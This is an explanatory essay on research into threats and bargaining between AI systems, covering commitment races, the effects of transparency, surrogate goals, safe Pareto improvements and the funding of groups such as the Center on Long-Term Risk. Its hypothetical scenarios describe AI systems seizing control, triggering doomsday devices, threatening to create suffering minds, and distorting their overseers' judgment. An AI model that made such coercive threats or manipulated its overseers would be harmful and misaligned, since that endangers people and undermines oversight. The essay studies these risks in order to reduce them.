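# Could research on threats between AI systems do harm? Backfire risks, moral disagreement and funding

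## What research on threats between AI systems is, and why its value is disputed

Research on threats between AI systems is a small field within AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Its researchers ask how AI systems might bargain with one another, commit to demands and threaten harm, and how to keep such bargaining from ending in catastrophe. Most of their methods come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Some of them worry that their findings could make threats more common or more effective.

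Anthony DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes a case that illustrates most of the problem. Two AI systems, A and B, are negotiating over which values to build into a successor, and each will try to seize control if the talks fail. They negotiate by simultaneously submitting programs to a central server, and the programs then determine the outcome. A's program demands a 50 percent share of the successor's values no matter what. B's program demands 80 percent and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130 percent, so they can't both be met, and the device goes off. If the device leaves nothing to divide, B loses too, because it would have been better off with the half that A would have left it.

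B makes a threat when it declares that it will trigger the device unless A gives way. The concession is what A would have to give up to avoid the harm, here 30 percentage points, since A wants 50 percent and B would leave it 20. A refuses and B's program triggers the device as B set it up to do, so this is an executed threat.

B's plan depends on commitment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as an actor binding itself to a course of action, so that it cannot back out or would face a penalty for doing so. The commitment is credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes bargaining failure as what happens when the parties lock in incompatible demands and each falls back on its outside option, which is what it does without a deal. An outside option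 can be as mild as leaving the disputed resource alone or as bad as war. The resource could be computing power, a legal settlement or payment for an AI's labor.

People also make threats, but researchers single out AI systems because software may be able to commit in ways that people cannot. For example, an AI system might credibly commit to erasing a secret, whereas a person cannot reliably forget one on request. An AI system could also hand its negotiations to a subagent whose instructions the other side can audit. Two such systems could each adopt the rule "cooperate if and only if the other has adopted this same rule", and so cooperate where they would otherwise betray each other. They could also hurry to bind themselves to high demands before the other does, which researchers call a commitment race. Much of this is still theory. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues noted that AI agents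 with such powers were not yet widespread.

### What the research produces, and on what scale

Researchers build theoretical models of when self-interested agents would each agree to a peaceful way of settling disputes, and of what might undermine their reasons for agreeing. This theory has led to proposals for bargaining methods, chiefly safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how parties bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. Researchers also test existing language models, for instance by looking for cases where a model endorses an irreversible commitment without considering safer alternatives.

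The research also includes advice to AI companies. DiGiovanni gives the example of a developer that strictly forbids its AI to change its own values without human approval. If a war between AI systems had wiped out humanity, this rule would stop the surviving AI from adopting a new goal that later threats might target instead of what it already values. He suggests a narrow exception for that situation, which would otherwise have little effect on safety.

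The group most closely tied to this work is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a charity registered in England and Wales. Its two main streams of research are safe Pareto improvements and "model personas", in particular how language models pick up malicious characters during training. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) asked donors for $400,000 to meet the 2026 budget. The Center planned to hire one to three researchers on personas, a community coordinator, and one conceptual researcher to study, among other things, when its own proposals might backfire. None of these posts was specifically for bargaining research. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reported that "very limited capacity" was holding back the bargaining agenda by the middle of 2026, and that one of the eight summer fellows was working on it.

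The Cooperative AI Foundation has more money and a wider remit. Macroscopic Ventures, a philanthropic funder, committed $15 million to it for research on how advanced AI can cooperate for everyone's benefit. *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Cecilia Elena Tilli, 2025) reports that the foundation awarded £657,000 in new grants during 2024 and selected 16 doctoral fellows from 150 applications.

In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offered up to $10 million for work on the safety of large populations of interacting agents. One grant can reach $1 million, two and a half times what the Center on Long-Term Risk hoped to raise for one year. Threats are at most a small part of the program. The closest of its four priority areas covers the protocols agents use to prove their identity, build reputations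 and make commitments.

These organizations share people and money. Macroscopic Ventures also gives to the Center on Long-Term Risk, according to the Center's *About us* page. Jesse Clifton, who directed the Center until January 2025, has since become a grantmaker at Macroscopic Ventures and a trustee of the foundation. In a group this small, a shared mistake about whether the research helps could probably go uncorrected for some time.

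### Why threats matter to people who want to prevent suffering

The Center's staff study threats mainly because of s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Those who suffer might be humans, animals or future artificial minds, if such minds can feel.

Threats can give an AI system a reason to cause suffering. A system that is merely indifferent to people might kill them, but it has little reason to make anyone suffer. A system making a threat needs an outcome that its target badly wants to avoid, and if the target cares about the welfare of others, that outcome may be their pain. Suppose that A, in the case above, cares a great deal about suffering. B might then get more by threatening to create vast numbers of suffering minds than by threatening to use a doomsday device. If A refused and B followed through, A would consider the result worse than an empty universe.

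Agents that can change their minds should rarely carry out threats, since doing so usually leaves the threatener worse off and comes too late to win the concession. This argument applies much less to agents that have bound themselves in advance to carry out their threats, and such credible commitments are the subject of this field.

### The worry that knowledge of commitment helps the threatener

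Clifton raised this problem early, in the agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Clifton worried that a better understanding of credible commitment might make coercive threats both more likely and more effective, when the research was meant to reduce them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page dates the agenda to 2020 and still counts it as an influence on the Center's priorities.

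In the opening case, B's threat influences A only if A believes that the device will go off. Suppose researchers work out how one AI system can prove to another what it will do. A and B can use the technique to secure a peace agreement. B can also use it to prove that the device is live, and can then demand more, or make threats that it would earlier have dropped because nobody would have believed them. Clifton also warned that people might apply idealized models of rationality naively and do more harm than good, as critics have said of some Cold War strategists. The agenda therefore included the dangers of the research as a topic to study.

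People in the field largely accept the point. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges that the abilities an AI system needs to honor agreements could also let it commit to coercive threats. It therefore favors differential progress, which means advancing protective knowledge ahead of dangerous knowledge. Hammond and colleagues call the ability to commit "dual-use" and doubt that anyone can fully isolate its good uses. Human law roughly separates the good uses from the bad, since courts enforce contracts but not blackmail. Hammond and colleagues hope that shared rules and reputation systems could do something similar for AI agents, though an agent could also build a reputation for carrying out threats.

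One defense of the research is that AI systems will learn to make commitments even without it. Hammond and colleagues expect developers to have incentives to build this ability because it makes many useful deals possible. On this view, the dangerous knowledge would emerge with or without the field, which would contribute the protective knowledge.

But this argument also reduces the benefits of the research. If capable systems can work out threats unaided, they may work out the remedies too, and DiGiovanni grants that they will likely use safe Pareto improvements by default. His case for the research is therefore more modest than a claim that nobody else will solve the problem. It rests on the remaining chance that early systems, or the people directing them, lock in a crude commitment before they have thought it through. He thinks the stakes are large enough for that chance to matter.

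### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about values

A backfire is an effect of a project that works against its funder's aim. A project can backfire in one respect and still do good overall. Sign uncertainty, which is more troublesome, means not knowing whether a project's total effect is good or bad. A donor who believes that a grant will prevent between one disaster and a thousand is unsure only about the size of the effect, and at worst would waste most of the money. If the grant could do anything from causing five hundred disasters to preventing a thousand, a bigger grant might do more damage.

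Some of the disagreement about whether this research does more good than harm is about facts. Suppose researchers publish a method that lets A inspect B's commitments before choosing its own. A could then see the doomsday program in time and avoid the collision. But B would also have more reason to install the program, since a threat is more useful to B if A can inspect it than if A has to take it on trust. Two donors with the same moral views could disagree about which effect is larger. Evidence could in principle settle their disagreement, even if nobody has good evidence yet.

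Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecast. Suppose everyone expects the research to make A give in, so that the device never goes off and B takes its 80 percent. A donor who mainly wants to prevent destruction will call that a success. Another may call it a loss, because they think that A's values would have made a far better future or that rewarding coercion is a harm in itself. These donors have different worldviews, meaning the moral views and attitudes to risk by which they judge outcomes.

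The Center on Long-Term Risk openly says that its staff prioritize reducing involuntary suffering and believe that even a great deal of happiness does not readily make up for suffering, especially extreme suffering. Many donors to AI safety would reject this view, and better forecasts will not change their minds because the disagreement is moral. A funder who represents several worldviews therefore needs some way to decide among them, such as a moral parliament, a model in which delegates for different moral views make decisions together.

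### Outcome robustness and implementation robustness

DiGiovanni's *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (November 2025) sets out a framework for finding where a well-meant project might go wrong, an idea he credits to Anni Leskelä. He calls an intervention robust to the extent that the argument for it does not depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate, such as undiscovered ways of backfiring.

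The framework starts from a target variable, which is the thing a project is supposed to change. In the opening case, we can take this to be the number of threats that are carried out. Outcome robustness means that moving the variable in the intended direction would be good despite deep uncertainty about the long-term future. Implementation robustness means that the project does move the variable that way, without causing other harm that outweighs the benefit. DiGiovanni's diagram shows three ways a project can fail.

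A project can hit its target and still make the world worse, which is a failure of outcome robustness. Suppose the device does not go off, and a successor with mostly B's values survives. Whether that is better than having no successor depends on what B values and on what the successor does over a very long future. In a similar example, DiGiovanni finds it unclear whether space colonization by humans would be better than colonization by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, because the two could differ in so many ways. Judgments about such outcomes depend heavily on people's worldviews.

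A project can also worsen the problem it is meant to reduce. For example, researchers might teach developers about commitment so that their systems avoid reckless threats, but B's developers might use the same material to build a commitment device that A will believe. If they deploy it against an A that has already bound itself to refuse, B carries out a threat that would otherwise not have happened. DiGiovanni compares this to AI safety work that makes companies complacent and so raises the risk that AI disempowers humanity.

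The research could also make executed threats between A and B rarer while making something else worse. Hammond and colleagues point out that ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, works better when the hacker can credibly promise to restore them. A tool that lets AI systems trust each other's promises might therefore help criminals extort ordinary people. DiGiovanni gives the example of safety work that raises the risk of extinction from some other cause, such as a great-power war with new weapons of mass destruction. Like complacency, such a side effect is a failure of implementation robustness. Disputes about it are mostly factual, at least until someone has to weigh the side effect against the gain.

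DiGiovanni warns that it is easy to check one of these conditions and forget the others. That mistake seems tempting with threats, because "fewer executed threats" sounds good even though it describes both a world in which B leaves A alone and one in which A always surrenders. A narrower target, such as fewer executed threats with both sides' demands unchanged, removes some of the doubt about the outcome but is harder to implement, because the project must also keep the demands from changing.

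The Center's researchers have moved partway toward such narrow targets. They test language models for unambiguous mistakes in reasoning about commitments rather than for broad bargaining habits. DiGiovanni says one reason is that even interventions meant to keep peaceful options open could have "large and negative off-target effects".

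## Game theory: when the ability to commit makes conflict worse

Being able to make binding commitments can help an AI system escape some conflicts that would otherwise be unavoidable, but it can also lead to conflicts that would not happen if nobody could make such commitments. Game theorists have worked out fairly exact conditions for both effects, mostly for idealized players.

### How commitment prevents conflict

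The standard example of the ability to commit helping is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) uses a divorce to illustrate how players can avoid mutual betrayal. Suppose each spouse gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that spouse gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by being aggressive, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1.

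Each spouse can now hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible lawyer, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive toward everyone else. If both hire flexible lawyers, both get 3. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer or to no lawyer faces aggression and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Hiring a flexible lawyer is a conditional commitment to cooperate if the other spouse has made the same commitment.

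Kalai and colleagues proved that, in any two-player game with finitely many strategies, suitable commitment devices can make any feasible outcome an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. In an equilibrium, neither player could gain by changing its own strategy alone. The devices are voluntary, so either player can still play the original game without one.

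Conditional commitments need careful wording because they can contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this circularity by having each commitment device respond to the other device rather than to the other device's final action. Two AI systems that could read each other's programs might commit in this way.

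Binding settlements also remove one of the causes of war that the political scientist James Fearon identified in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). Fearon asked why rational states would ever fight, since both would be better off agreeing to the war's result in advance and saving the cost. He found two convincing answers. States have private information about their strength and resolve, along with reasons to misrepresent it, and they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. (He found a third answer, that some prizes cannot be divided, less compelling.)

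Fearon illustrates the problem of trust with two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can credibly promise not to. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and war would cost each 10. Whoever strikes first wins 70 percent of the time, so striking first is worth 60 on average after the cost of war. Each side would therefore need at least 60 from a peaceful settlement, and no split of 100 can give both that much. If both could bind themselves not to strike first, an even split would hold, because each would get 50, more than the 40 it could expect from a war on equal terms.

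Fearon doubts that the extreme version of this problem is common. Even in July 1914, when European leaders believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, he does not find them reasoning that one side would attack whatever settlement they reached. He thinks preventive war is more common. In a preventive war, a declining state attacks because its rising rival can't commit to restraint once it is stronger. A binding promise would solve that problem too.

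Commitment can even help when one side has private information. Before going to war in 1904, Japan knew much better than Russia how well its army would fight. Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its strength, and Japan could not reveal its plan without making the plan less likely to work. An AI system in Japan's position might reveal such a plan only if the other side had committed not to exploit the information. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) proved that agents who can make their promises and disclosures conditional in this way can reach efficient outcomes despite private information. They describe the result as an upper bound on what advanced technology could achieve.

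These theorems show that a good equilibrium exists, but there are usually many equilibria, and the players may disagree about which is best. For example, in 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk reported on a learning algorithm that reaches cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It often failed when separately trained agents had to choose between two agreements, each favoring one of them.

### Two AI systems split 100

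A simple example shows how commitment can cause conflict. Two AI systems, A and B, must divide 100 units of computing power. Each can stay flexible or lock in a demand for 60. If both stay flexible, they split the units evenly. If only one locks in, the other gives way, because getting 40 is better than a fight. If both lock in, their demands add up to 120, so they fight and each loses 40. The table gives A's payoff first.

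| | B stays flexible | B locks in |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A locks in** | 60, 40 | −40, −40 |

The game has two equilibria in which one system locks in and the other gives way. Neither system has an obvious claim to the better role, so game theorists also look at the mixed equilibrium, in which each system locks in with the same probability *p*. If A stays flexible, it expects 40*p* + 50(1 − *p*), or 50 − 10*p*. If A locks in, it expects −40*p* + 60(1 − *p*), or 60 − 100*p*. A is willing to randomize only if the two are equal, which gives 90*p* = 10 and *p* = 1/9.

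Each system therefore locks in one time in nine, and they fight one time in 81. Each system's expected payoff is about 48.9, compared with 50 if neither could commit. The ability to commit would benefit either system if the other lacked it, but when both have it, both end up slightly worse off.

A loss of 1.1 seems tolerable, but it depends on each system correctly judging how likely the other is to lock in. Suppose each believes the other will lock in only 5 percent of the time. Each then expects 55 from locking in and 49.5 from staying flexible, so both lock in and they are certain to fight. As Clifton notes in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), rational agents can end up in this conflict because rationality doesn't guarantee that they know each other's strategies.

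In the mixed equilibrium, fights are rarer when the systems would lose more from them. If each system lost 950 in a fight instead of 40, each would lock in only one time in 100, and they would fight one time in 10,000. But only the systems' own losses deter them, so a fight that also harmed people or animals neither system cared about would be no less likely.

The example also suggests that better commitment technology would add the most risk while attempts to commit still rarely work. Suppose that attempts to lock in sometimes fail, and that a system whose attempt fails stays flexible. If attempts work 5 percent of the time, a collision is unlikely enough that both systems always try, and they fight one time in 400. The risk rises as the technology improves, until attempts work one time in nine and the systems fight one time in 81. After that, the systems try less often as the technology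 gets better, and the risk stays the same.

### Commitment races

So far, A and B have chosen at the same moment. If A can commit first and prove it, B's best reply is to give way, and A gets 60. Each system therefore has an incentive to commit first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this could push AI systems to bind themselves before they have thought carefully. Being first mostly means committing before learning about the other system's commitment, rather than committing earlier by the clock. A system that already knew about the other's commitment would adapt to it.

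Kokotajlo gives an example in which neither side means to be aggressive. Two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution gives as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both are respectable formulas for a fair division, but they sometimes give different answers. Years later the systems meet, each sees the other as a bully, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

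Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems might not see this coming, because they would be under pressure to commit early and might not yet be wise in the relevant ways. To the objection that humans seldom get into such fights, he answers that an AI system can bind itself just by altering its code, and may have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He isn't certain that the problem is large. His replies make a race plausible, but they are little help in estimating how often one would happen.

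Delays in verification make a collision more likely. Suppose that A locks in at noon and B needs an hour to confirm it. B may lock in during that hour, either because it hasn't heard about A's commitment or because it suspects a bluff. The result is then the same as if they had committed simultaneously. Faster verification leaves less time for this to happen, but it also makes being first more valuable, since a system that can prove its commitment at once is more likely to collect its 60.

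Making commitments revocable may not help. Suppose that each system can choose between a hard lock and a soft one, which it releases if it finds that the other has locked in too. If both choose soft locks, both release them and get 50 each. If only one chooses a hard lock, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both choose hard locks, each loses 40. These are the payoffs in the table, with "soft lock" in place of "flexible", so each system has as much reason as before to choose the hard lock. Adding soft locks as an option therefore doesn't change the game, though an outside authority would change it by banning hard locks.

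Clifton suggests giving AI systems a series of fallback bargaining procedures. If their first commitments conflict, they try a second procedure, then a third if that fails too. This could help a good deal if both systems had adopted compatible fallbacks. However, a system that refuses to move past its first commitment can still exploit one that is willing to do so.

Keeping a commitment revocable can also make it harder for others to believe. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, an automated system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack incapacitated the country's leaders. Hammond and colleagues use it as an example of a deterrent that, once triggered, would have left little chance to correct a mistake. They point out that some commitments are credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives each side a reason to hand the decision to a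 machine.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligence could resist pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and narrowed the claim: the proposed solution could keep a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster. Not simulating the other side does protect a system from being bullied, but if both systems do this, they commit without knowing what the other will do and can end up with incompatible commitments.

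### Two effects of transparency

Letting AI systems inspect each other's commitments helps them avoid clashing commitments but also gives them more reason to bind themselves. More transparency can therefore increase conflict up to a point and then reduce it.

Suppose that A moves first in the game above and that B detects a lock by A with some probability. B gives way if it detects a lock, and otherwise locks in half the time out of habit. If A stays flexible, it expects 45, the average of 40 and 50. When B detects 60 percent of locks, A would expect only 40 from locking in, so it stays flexible and there is no conflict. When B detects 80 percent, A expects 50 from locking in, so it locks in. B then misses the lock 20 percent of the time and locks in too in half of those cases, so better detection has raised the risk of conflict from zero to 10 percent.

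With perfect detection the risk falls back to zero, although A now takes 60 every time. A more sophisticated B would change its habit, so these figures aren't a forecast. They illustrate Clifton's warning that small improvements in commitment and disclosure could worsen conflict, even if perfect versions of both would eliminate conflicts caused by secrecy and mistrust. Even then, agents might make incompatible commitments, because they sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to.

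### Threats: fewer refusals, but more attempts

A threatener plans to harm its target, unlike two systems that both demand 60, and it can choose how many threats to make. Greater credibility affects both the number of threats and the share that targets refuse, so whether Clifton is right to worry about emboldened threateners depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose threateners make 10 threats in some period, targets refuse 30 percent of them, and the threateners carry out every refused threat. The result is 3 threats carried out and 7 concessions. A new technique for proving commitments then raises the number of threats to 40.

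| Threats made | Share that targets refuse | Executed threats | Concessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 |
| 40 | 5% | 2 | 38 |
| 40 | 7.5% | 3 | 37 |
| 40 | 10% | 4 | 36 |

Threateners execute fewer threats than before if targets refuse less than 7.5 percent of the 40 threats, and more if targets refuse a larger share. Concessions grow about fivefold in all three cases. A researcher who counted only executed threats would call the case with 5 percent refusals a success, though targets now give in 38 times instead of 7.

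Whether refusals would fall that far depends on why targets refuse. Some refuse because they think the threatener is bluffing, and proof of commitment should change their minds. Others refuse on principle, or because meeting the demand would be worse for them than the harm. If 5 of the original 30 percentage points came from principled refusers, and the new targets were similar, the technique would reduce executed threats to 2. But the new targets may well differ, since some of the extra threats presumably looked too unpromising to make before.

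A threatener without a binding commitment can also back down when its target refuses. If threateners had been backing down half the time, only 1.5 threats would have been carried out to begin with, and targets would have to refuse no more than 3.75 percent of the new threats to keep that number from rising. A threatener can also use its extra credibility to demand more. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* explains that a coercing state wants the largest concession it can get without fighting, and that larger demands carry a greater risk of war. Better proof of commitment might therefore lead to larger demands and leave refusals as common as before.

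Targets can also use commitment. If a target has visibly committed to refusing, most threateners have little reason to threaten it. But if the threatener has already committed, or doesn't notice the target's commitment, the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. Surrogate goals are one proposal for making that outcome less harmful.

### Would advanced AI systems avoid conflict without help?

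Research on conflict between advanced AI systems has little to contribute if those systems would keep the peace anyway. The argument for expecting peace is that when a conflict is costly for everyone involved, there is by definition some other outcome that all of them would prefer, and highly intelligent systems ought to find it. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni examined this argument in a 2022 sequence of essays. They concluded that technical research on conflict makes a difference only if AI systems sometimes fail to avoid costly conflict on their own and ordinary alignment work doesn't already do everything that can be done about it.

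The case for the first condition starts with timing. Clifton grants that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, may be much better than people at keeping promises and proving what it knows. But early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can redesign themselves or inspect a rival. Even a system that could make itself transparent might find it too risky to take the time while rivals were catching up. Later, some facts may be too complex to prove. Disclosure may not be practical if the only way to learn how hard a vast AI civilization would fight is to run a highly resource-intensive simulation of it.

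Some systems may also mind conflict less than expected. Clifton thinks it unlikely that an AI system would be purely spiteful, or would rather punish a rival forever than settle. But milder versions of these preferences still reduce the number of deals that a system prefers to fighting. Training could produce them by accident, for example if developers keep whichever agent scores highest relative to its opponents, because an agent can then improve its chances by harming the others.

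Together, these reasons make a decent case that AI systems will not always avoid conflict, especially early on. They are weaker evidence about mature systems, except for the problem of incompatible commitments, which greater ability does not automatically solve.

The second condition concerns intent alignment, meaning that an AI system tries to do what its overseers want. An aligned system would presumably consult its overseers before starting a war, and they would usually say no. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni reply that the system might already have locked in a bad way of bargaining or unintentionally distorted its overseers' judgment. A catastrophe might also leave nobody able to step in. Research could matter even if alignment failed, because developers might still end up with less spiteful systems if they avoided rewarding agents for beating one another.

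Another objection is that aligned AI assistants could do this research later and much faster. The three authors take it seriously enough to recommend setting aside questions that can wait. In 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk gave several reasons not to leave everything to the assistants. Alignment might fail before they could help, or competition might leave them no time to do the research. The first aligned systems will have to bargain over the design of their successors, so their initial approach needs to be good enough not to lock in a disaster.

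If all this is right, research on conflict matters mainly during an early period, when AI systems can do great damage but cannot yet commit or verify reliably. The theorems about commitment and disclosure assume that systems can do both reliably, but early systems could do so only partially, and partial improvements can increase conflict. The theorems therefore give little support to general work on making commitments more credible.

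They also don't count against work on caution. Clifton proposes an "overseer's manual" that would list which kinds of reasoning about commitments people should encourage in an aligned AI system and which they should discourage. In the split-100 game, persuading A to stay flexible rules out a fight whatever B does, but a B that knows about A's caution can lock in safely and take 60. This kind of caution reduces conflict partly by making concessions more likely.

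If AI systems are likely to avoid conflict without help, that also limits the benefits of research more than its harms. Suppose they would avoid nine conflicts in ten anyway. Even the best research could prevent only the tenth, but a commitment technique that arrived too early could still cause some of the other nine.

### What the models leave out

Most of these results are for two players, and adding more can reverse them. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, several parties can each declare before a vote that they will reject any offer below some threshold, and each declaration binds with some probability. If everyone must agree, a wasteful equilibrium always exists. Efficient ones exist only if there are few enough parties and their commitments are reliable enough, so more reliable commitments can help. If a majority is enough to pass a proposal, every equilibrium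 is efficient. The voting rule may therefore matter more than the parties' ability to commit. A two-party model can't show this if either party can block a deal, because every deal then needs unanimous agreement.

The players in these models also choose whatever maximizes their expected payoff, given what they believe. Trained AI systems may instead follow habits learned from human writing or their training environments, and their reasons for committing to a demand may not appear in the models' payoffs. Experiments are needed to find out how these systems behave.

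Even for ideal players, the effect of better commitment depends on quantities that game theory takes as given. Measured by the number of threats carried out, the technique that led to 40 threats did good if targets refused 5 percent of them and harm if they refused 10 percent. A funder can use game theory to calculate the dividing line, 7.5 percent, but not to learn which side of it real targets would fall on.

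## Game theory: how proposals to defuse threats can backfire

Because the overall effect of better commitment is hard to predict, some researchers look for methods that would change what happens when bargaining fails without affecting demands or refusals. Work on these methods is the research on threats most likely to be acceptable to people with very different moral views.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a goal added to an agent to draw threats away from what it originally cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann published the first account, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, a year later.

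In Baumann's example, Alice expects Bob to demand money and threaten to kill her if she refuses. She changes her values so that she also cares strongly about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across from existing. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice dreads the sphere as much as death, so she pays as often as before. But if she refuses and Bob carries out his new threat, he makes the sphere and Alice stays alive.

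Surrogate goals don't stop extortion, so Alice still loses money whenever she gives in. Baumann argues that the ideal surrogate goal leaves threats against her exactly as attractive to Bob as they were, a property Baumann calls threatener-neutrality. If the new goal made threats less profitable, Bob might punish Alice for adopting it, and the punishment would fall on what she originally cared about. If it made threats more profitable, he would extort her more often.

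In practice, Bob needs a small reason to switch targets, and DiGiovanni describes a policy that gives him one. Suppose Bob would lose 10 units of utility by killing Alice and 9.9 by carrying out the sphere threat. Under the policy, Alice responds to both threats in exactly the same way. Bob is then equally likely to get the money with either threat, but he loses slightly less with the sphere if she refuses, so he prefers to threaten the sphere.

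An AI system that cares about suffering could protect itself in the same way. A threatener that might otherwise have created suffering minds could gain just as much by threatening to make spheres. Baumann also suggests a surrogate goal whose violation would be good by the agent's original values, so that carrying out a threat would improve the world. He thinks this version is particularly brittle.

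### Simulated conflict and renegotiation

Two parties can also agree to bargain as they otherwise would and, if bargaining fails, to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives a simpler version in which a lottery decides who gets a disputed territory. If side A would have had a 70 percent chance of winning the war, it has a 70 percent chance of winning the lottery. Each side is as likely to get the territory as before, and neither suffers the losses of a war. DiGiovanni counts single combat between two champions in place of their armies as a historical precedent.

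Simulated conflict is one form of renegotiation. A renegotiation program works like this:

1. It checks whether the other side's program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its default strategy.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both sides followed their defaults.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, each program proposes one that is better for at least one side and worse for neither.
4. If the proposals match, both programs carry them out. Otherwise they return to their defaults.

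DiGiovanni applies renegotiation to the doomsday device. A still demands 50 percent and B still demands 80. When the demands clash, both programs propose that each side attempt a takeover without any doomsday devices, so A and B still fight for control, but the device doesn't go off.

### What makes an improvement safe

All of these methods are meant to be safe Pareto improvements, a term that DiGiovanni and colleagues define formally. Let *p* be the list of strategies that the parties would otherwise use, and let *U*ᵢ(*p*) be the payoff to party *i*. A transformation *f* replaces each strategy with a new one. It is a safe Pareto improvement if

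*U*ᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*p*) for every party *i* and every possible *p*,

and if at least one party does strictly better for at least one *p*.

Because the condition covers every *p*, nobody has to agree on what is fair or predict how the parties would have bargained. Such predictions are often hard. Suppose you can either give Alice and Bob $5 each or let them play Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) points out that the better choice depends on which of several equilibria they would reach in Chicken.

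Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (2022). In their model, people send delegates to play a game and can change the delegates' instructions, for instance to pursue different payoffs. They assume that delegates never choose an action if another would be better whatever the opponent does. They also assume that delegates play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of the payoffs. From these assumptions, which DiGiovanni calls mild, they prove conditions under which new instructions can make everyone better off, without assigning probabilities to what the delegates will do.

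In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) illustrate the approach with the game of Chicken. The players write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper, and binding commitments translate the slips into real actions and payments.

| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
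| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players face the same trade-offs as before and have no reason to take more risks. In the mixed equilibrium, each player dares one time in six in both versions. Yet neither player does worse in any outcome. Most of the gains come from an extra move by player 2 that is worth 8 to player 1 and nothing to player 2. Player 2 would never make this move unprompted, but under the agreement player 2 makes it and player 1 compensates player 2.

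DiGiovanni and colleagues asked whether each party would choose such a method for itself. In their model, players submit programs that can read each other's code, and each player maximizes its expected payoff given its beliefs about the others. They proved that players can use renegotiation programs to produce a safe Pareto improvement. They also proved that no player expects to lose by switching to such a program if the players are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

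Their main theorem limits the damage when players want different improvements. Suppose two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. One slot is worth 3 to the first assistant's employer and 1 to the second's, another slot reverses these values, and a third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant holds out for its employer's favorite, no meeting happens and both employers get nothing. Under somewhat stronger assumptions about beliefs, the theorem guarantees each player at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, which here is 1, so nobody ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. A player can fairly safely offer a fallback like the third slot, since the other side gains no more from it than from the player's complete surrender. The three authors also proved that no higher payoff is guaranteed.

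This is a much stronger result than showing that a good outcome is possible, but it depends on an idealized setting in which the players read each other's code exactly and submit their programs independently. DiGiovanni has since reported that the published algorithm behind the theorem offers the fallback unconditionally, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder. Making the offer conditional appears to solve this problem, but as of April 2026 he had not yet confirmed that the formal argument still worked.

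### Two dangers the methods are meant to avoid

An attempt to prevent conflict can backfire by changing what the parties demand. Their demands are more likely to clash if they demand more, and others can exploit a party that demands less, as B could exploit a cautious A in the split-100 game. DiGiovanni argues that surrogate goals and simulated conflict avoid both dangers because each party makes the same demands as it would have under its original strategy.

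In the earlier example, threateners made 10 threats and targets refused 3. If every target had a perfect surrogate goal, the threateners would still make 10 threats, win 7 concessions and carry out 3 threats, but those 3 would destroy nothing that the targets originally cared about. This outcome would be much better for a donor who wants to prevent suffering and no worse for one who objects to rewarding coercion. Few other proposals in this field could satisfy both donors.

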